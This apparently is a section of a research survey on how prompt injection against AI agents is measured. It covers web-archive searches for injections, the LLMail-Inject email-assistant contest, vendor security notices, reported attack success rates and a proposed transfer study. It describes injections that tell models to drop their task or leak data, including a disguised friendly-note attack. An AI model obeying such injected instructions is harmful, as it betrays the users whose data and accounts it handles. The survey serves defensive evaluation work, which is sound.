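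Two decades after the DARPA tests, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. In more than half, the evaluation was at least partly limited to laboratory tests, with no discussion of the practical limits. In a survey about the findings, 92% of the authors who responded agreed that this is common in security papers.

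An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows a simple way to notice when test data is too easy. It used a public dataset of two hours of traffic from a small network as the Mirai malware spread through it. Ordinary activity seems to stop as soon as the attack begins. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets with no false alarms, while a far more complex neural detector caught 87.3%. The rule's success means that the data was too easy to justify the complex detector. Arp and colleagues don't suggest that counting packets would stop Mirai in the wild. Someone testing an agent can run a similarly crude rule, such as one based on message length, and distrust the testbed if the rule does well.

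### Injections on the public web

Researchers can search the public web for injections instead of simulating it, and several teams did so in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) covered 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches individually or in groups. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers.

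This produced 15,387 confirmed injections, of which 12,075 came from the archive. Only the archive can support an estimate of how common injections are, which is about 8 affected pages per million. That happens to be close to the 10 attacks per million documents in the earlier example on false alarms. However, many of these injections aren't aimed at an agent's user.

| Apparent purpose (an injection can have several) | Injections |
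|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keeping AI systems from reusing the content | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Redirecting the model, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Theft, a standard attacker's goal in agent benchmarks, accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. The attackers also differ. In WASP, an ordinary member posts the injection on someone else's platform. In the archive, site operators planted 81% of the injections themselves, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user contributions. These differences don't make the benchmarks wrong, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, where an agent with access to someone's mail or money does much of its work.

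Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates by shared words, and 54 of these covered 95% of the injections. They suggest that defences could achieve a lot by targeting those 54. That would stop many injections of the kind they found, but the 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts injections rather than authors. One operator who puts the same text on hundreds of pages counts as much as hundreds of separate people. Four of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on a single host.

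The search also favoured familiar wording, because it could find only injections containing a variant of a phrase researchers, companies or bloggers had already published. This helps explain why 99% of the injections in the dataset openly tell the model to drop its task and do something else. The search would miss an injection that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague, because it contains no such phrase. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss implicit, disguised and non-English injections, as well as pages that show an injection only to AI agents, and they describe their count as a lower bound. They also mention that the security company Palo Alto Networks has reported finding disguised injections in its own internet data.

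To test whether the injections work, the researchers gave 13 models 100 pages each in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% with the full server response. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models reading plain text. Models whose weights aren't public followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs.

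These rates are hard to apply to agents. The models had no tools, so a successful injection could, for example, switch a summary to German but could not move money. Some of the apparent resistance was also a failure to process the input, because the full server response was too long for some models and 26% of those runs ended in an error. About half of the injections were in the server's response headers, which a model given only the page's visible text never sees. Unless the sample excluded such cases, the success rate was higher among models that read the injection.

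Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports on a search of the same archive. Google matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and finished with human review. Most of the initial matches were research papers, teaching material and articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues similarly rejected 57% of their matches in the archive. A detector that flagged those phrases would have been wrong more often than right on the public web. This is good real-world evidence for including quoted attacks among the decoys.

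Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction, but little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose 32%. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and the two editions of the archive don't contain the same pages. The rise is therefore weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, and it doesn't show how many succeed.

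Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Google's results alongside a search by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". Copying would also explain the repeated templates, and Khodayari and colleagues, who saw the same pattern, don't treat it as proof of coordination.

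### People who know the defence and want to win

Contests show what people write when they have a specific target, whereas web searches find text left for any machine that happens to read it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send an unauthorised message. The challenge ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The organisers told participants which defences were running and how they worked, and reported after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

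One successful attack email reads like a note from a stressed friend, who asks the recipient to send a forgotten confirmation and promises pizza and beer in return. A search for stock phrases would probably have missed it.

Unlike a web search, the challenge recorded every failure, and it recorded where each attempt failed. The figures for the first phase are rounded.

| | Not detected | Detected |
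|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| The assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| It also used the right address and content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Only the 3,000 submissions in the first column, less than 1% of the total, count as complete attacks. The emails that the defences caught were far better at hijacking the assistant than those that got through. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which disguising an attack tends to make it less effective. The gap may also be partly due to the undetected group probably including emails from levels that had no detector. Many testbeds skip some of these steps and put the attack straight in front of the agent, which can overstate the risk from attackers who have to get through every step.

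The 1% figure is a poor measure of the assistant's safety because participants could fail hundreds of times and still win. The next table counts teams instead, for the level where they had to steal a profit forecast from another email. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average failed attempts first (all levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
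| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text, to see whether its task has changed. The averages in the last column vary greatly between teams and exclude every team that gave up.

Even this challenge differs from a real deployment. The mailbox was invented, each of the four levels had a single fixed user request, and nearly all the attacks had the same goal. A criminal would get less feedback than the participants did, but might have more time and more to gain.

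The challenge provides rare evidence of how quickly attacks change. For the second phase, which began about five weeks after the first ended, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports on classifiers that predict from an email's text how far the attack will get. When training and test emails came from a random split, predictions of whether the assistant would call the email tool had an F1 score of 0.527. When the classifier was trained on the first phase and tested on the second, the score was 0.077, or 0.137 with the best threshold chosen after the fact. New attacks can't explain the whole drop, because the assistant's defences had also changed and the same email could now have a different outcome. A deployed detector has to handle both kinds of change, and a random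 split doesn't test for either.

Other contests have more varied goals. Gray Swan's competitions covered many kinds of agent, and in the AgentBeats contest some techniques recurred across quite different applications. The organisers know how many attempts failed, but outsiders often can't study the failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the collection behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* has not been released, and that the organisers of a later contest published only the lower-quality part of their data.

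### Compromised products

In 2025 Microsoft issued a public security notice, CVE-2025-32711, for its 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could make the assistant disclose information by putting an injection in an email. The notice is better evidence than any simulation that such attacks can work on a deployed product with its real permissions and filters. Khodayari and colleagues cite similar reports on Perplexity's Comet browser and on AI agents in GitHub's automation service.

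Reports like these can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody files a security notice for an attack that the assistant ignored. A product may have many notices because it is weak or because many researchers test it. The notices also show that a weakness existed, but not whether criminals used it.

About 2,000 people tried to hack one email assistant, and its owner counted the attempts, which is unusual for a real deployment. All 6,000 failed. But this was a single assistant with one secret, and most of the visitors were presumably curious rather than determined.

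| Source | Attacks it favours | Are failures on record? |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Familiar phrases on public pages | No, only the text and not what agents did with it |
| LLMail-Inject | Persistent attempts at one goal, by people who know the defence | Yes, for every attempt |
| Other public contests | Whatever the prize rules reward | Yes, but often not in public |
| Security notices | Successes that someone found and disclosed | No |
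| Developers' system cards | Attacks that the developer chose or commissioned | Usually as a rate |

### One model, many scores

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarises the injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
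| Restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

Each of these is a correct measure of how often injections succeed against Opus 4.6. A company that wants a coding agent and one that wants an agent to operate a desktop would correctly reach opposite conclusions about the model.

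The last two figures may also come from a small test, since they exactly match 11 and 8 successes out of 14 scenarios. If so, the whole benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

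None of these figures comes from live use. Even for the browser extension Claude for Chrome, Anthropic measured the safeguards with an internal attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. It tested each model without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones, which is useful because customers get the model and the safeguards together. OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from its own attacker, and Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini models without Google's added protections.

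Without exposing anybody's mail, a developer could publish some figures from live use, such as how many injections its filters caught per million documents and how many of those a person confirmed. These counts would still leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer may not need exact success rates if a benchmark ranks products correctly. The LLMail-Inject data allows a small check of such rankings. After the challenge, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that had not taken part and compared the results with published benchmark scores.

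| Model | AgentDojo | Replayed human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Under 5% | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |

Both tests rank the three models in the same order, though that would happen by chance one time in six. The gaps between the models are very different. GPT-5 looks at least a hundred times safer than GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but only about two and a half times safer on the human attacks. Anyone who used AgentDojo to decide how much that upgrade was worth would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

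The figures in the second column aren't forecasts either. Most of the replayed attacks seem to have already worked on another model, since only 11% of first-phase submissions had triggered the email tool at all. The setting also affected the success rate. When Abdelnabi and colleagues moved the same attacks unchanged from the email assistant to a simple coding agent, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%.

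Rankings of defences are less stable. Text classifiers were the weakest detectors in the challenge, but a simple classifier had cut attack success to 8% on AgentDojo's fixed templates. When the organisers replayed the attacks that had worked in the first phase, the language model judge caught the most, at 99.4%. It caught 96.5% of those from the second phase and came third, behind two newer versions of TaskTracker that caught over 99%.

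The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 ranked between two of the company's earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use, but had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early speech recognition researcher, who had seen comparisons of methods change with every new test collection until the collections became much larger.

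These comparisons are all between tests. Ranking the products by how well they resist attacks in real deployments would require knowing how many attacks each had faced and resisted, and neither the web searches nor the security notices provide those numbers.

### Designing a transfer study

A transfer study checks whether a test's predictions hold in a real deployment. A company that runs an agent could carry one out in four steps.

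Before anyone looks at deployment data, the team writes down the attack success rate and false positive rate it expects for each defence, broken down by technique and kind of document. It also writes down how large an error would count as a failed prediction, and gives a dated copy of all this to an outsider. To check a ranking, the team should include at least five defences or configurations, because a random ordering of five would match the predicted order only one time in 120.

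Next, the team runs the defences on a random sample of the documents that the agent actually reads. This step follows Mahoney and Chan's method of bringing real traffic into the test, and it requires no attacks. With the owners' consent, the team can run it inside the company's own systems, so that only counts leave the company. People then read every flagged document to see whether the alarm was false. This is the cheapest of the four steps, and it addresses McHugh's main objection to the DARPA data.

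The third step is to attack the deployed configuration, meaning the same model version, prompts, thresholds, permissions and spam filter that customers have. This requires permission from the company, the model's provider and anyone whose content is involved. The team sends the attacks to test accounts that contain planted secrets among donated real mail, and every attacker's address belongs to the team. Real mail also removes some clues that might show the model it is being tested. Half the attacks should be copied word for word from the testbed, and half should be written by new authors. If the old attacks do about as well as predicted and the new ones do much better, the testbed's environment was realistic but its attacks were too weak. If the old attacks don't perform as predicted, the environment was unrealistic.

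Random sampling can't replace these planted attacks. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about one in every 124,000 random web pages would contain a familiar injection.

Finally, like the LLMail-Inject organisers, the team compares the prediction with the result at each stage, not just in total. In this invented example, the team sends 400 attacks by email.

| Stage | Predicted | Observed |
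|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the agent | 100% | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| The detector misses it | 10% | 70 of 280 (25%) |
| The agent obeys | 40% | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Overall attack success | 4% | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |

The overall prediction is close to the observed attack success rate of 3.5% (95% interval 2.1% to 5.8%, if the attacks are independent), but only because its errors cancel out. The detector misses two and a half times as many attacks as predicted, while the spam filter and a more cautious agent make up for it. If the company then connects the agent to a chat system that has no spam filter, attack success will rise to about 5%, and the company will have had no warning from the testbed about the detector.

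The team should check false alarms the same way. Suppose it predicted that the detector would flag 1% of harmless documents, but in deployment the detector flags 80 of 2,000, or 4%. If 60 of the 80 are automatic notices about passwords and deliveries, the testbed probably contained too few of them, and the team can add some and run the test again. If the 80 are spread evenly across all kinds of mail, adding notices won't help, and the cause is more likely to be the detector's threshold or its training data.

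The results will go out of date as the product and the attacks change, so the team should repeat at least the third step after each major release. The team can keep part of the attack set unchanged so that results stay comparable across releases.
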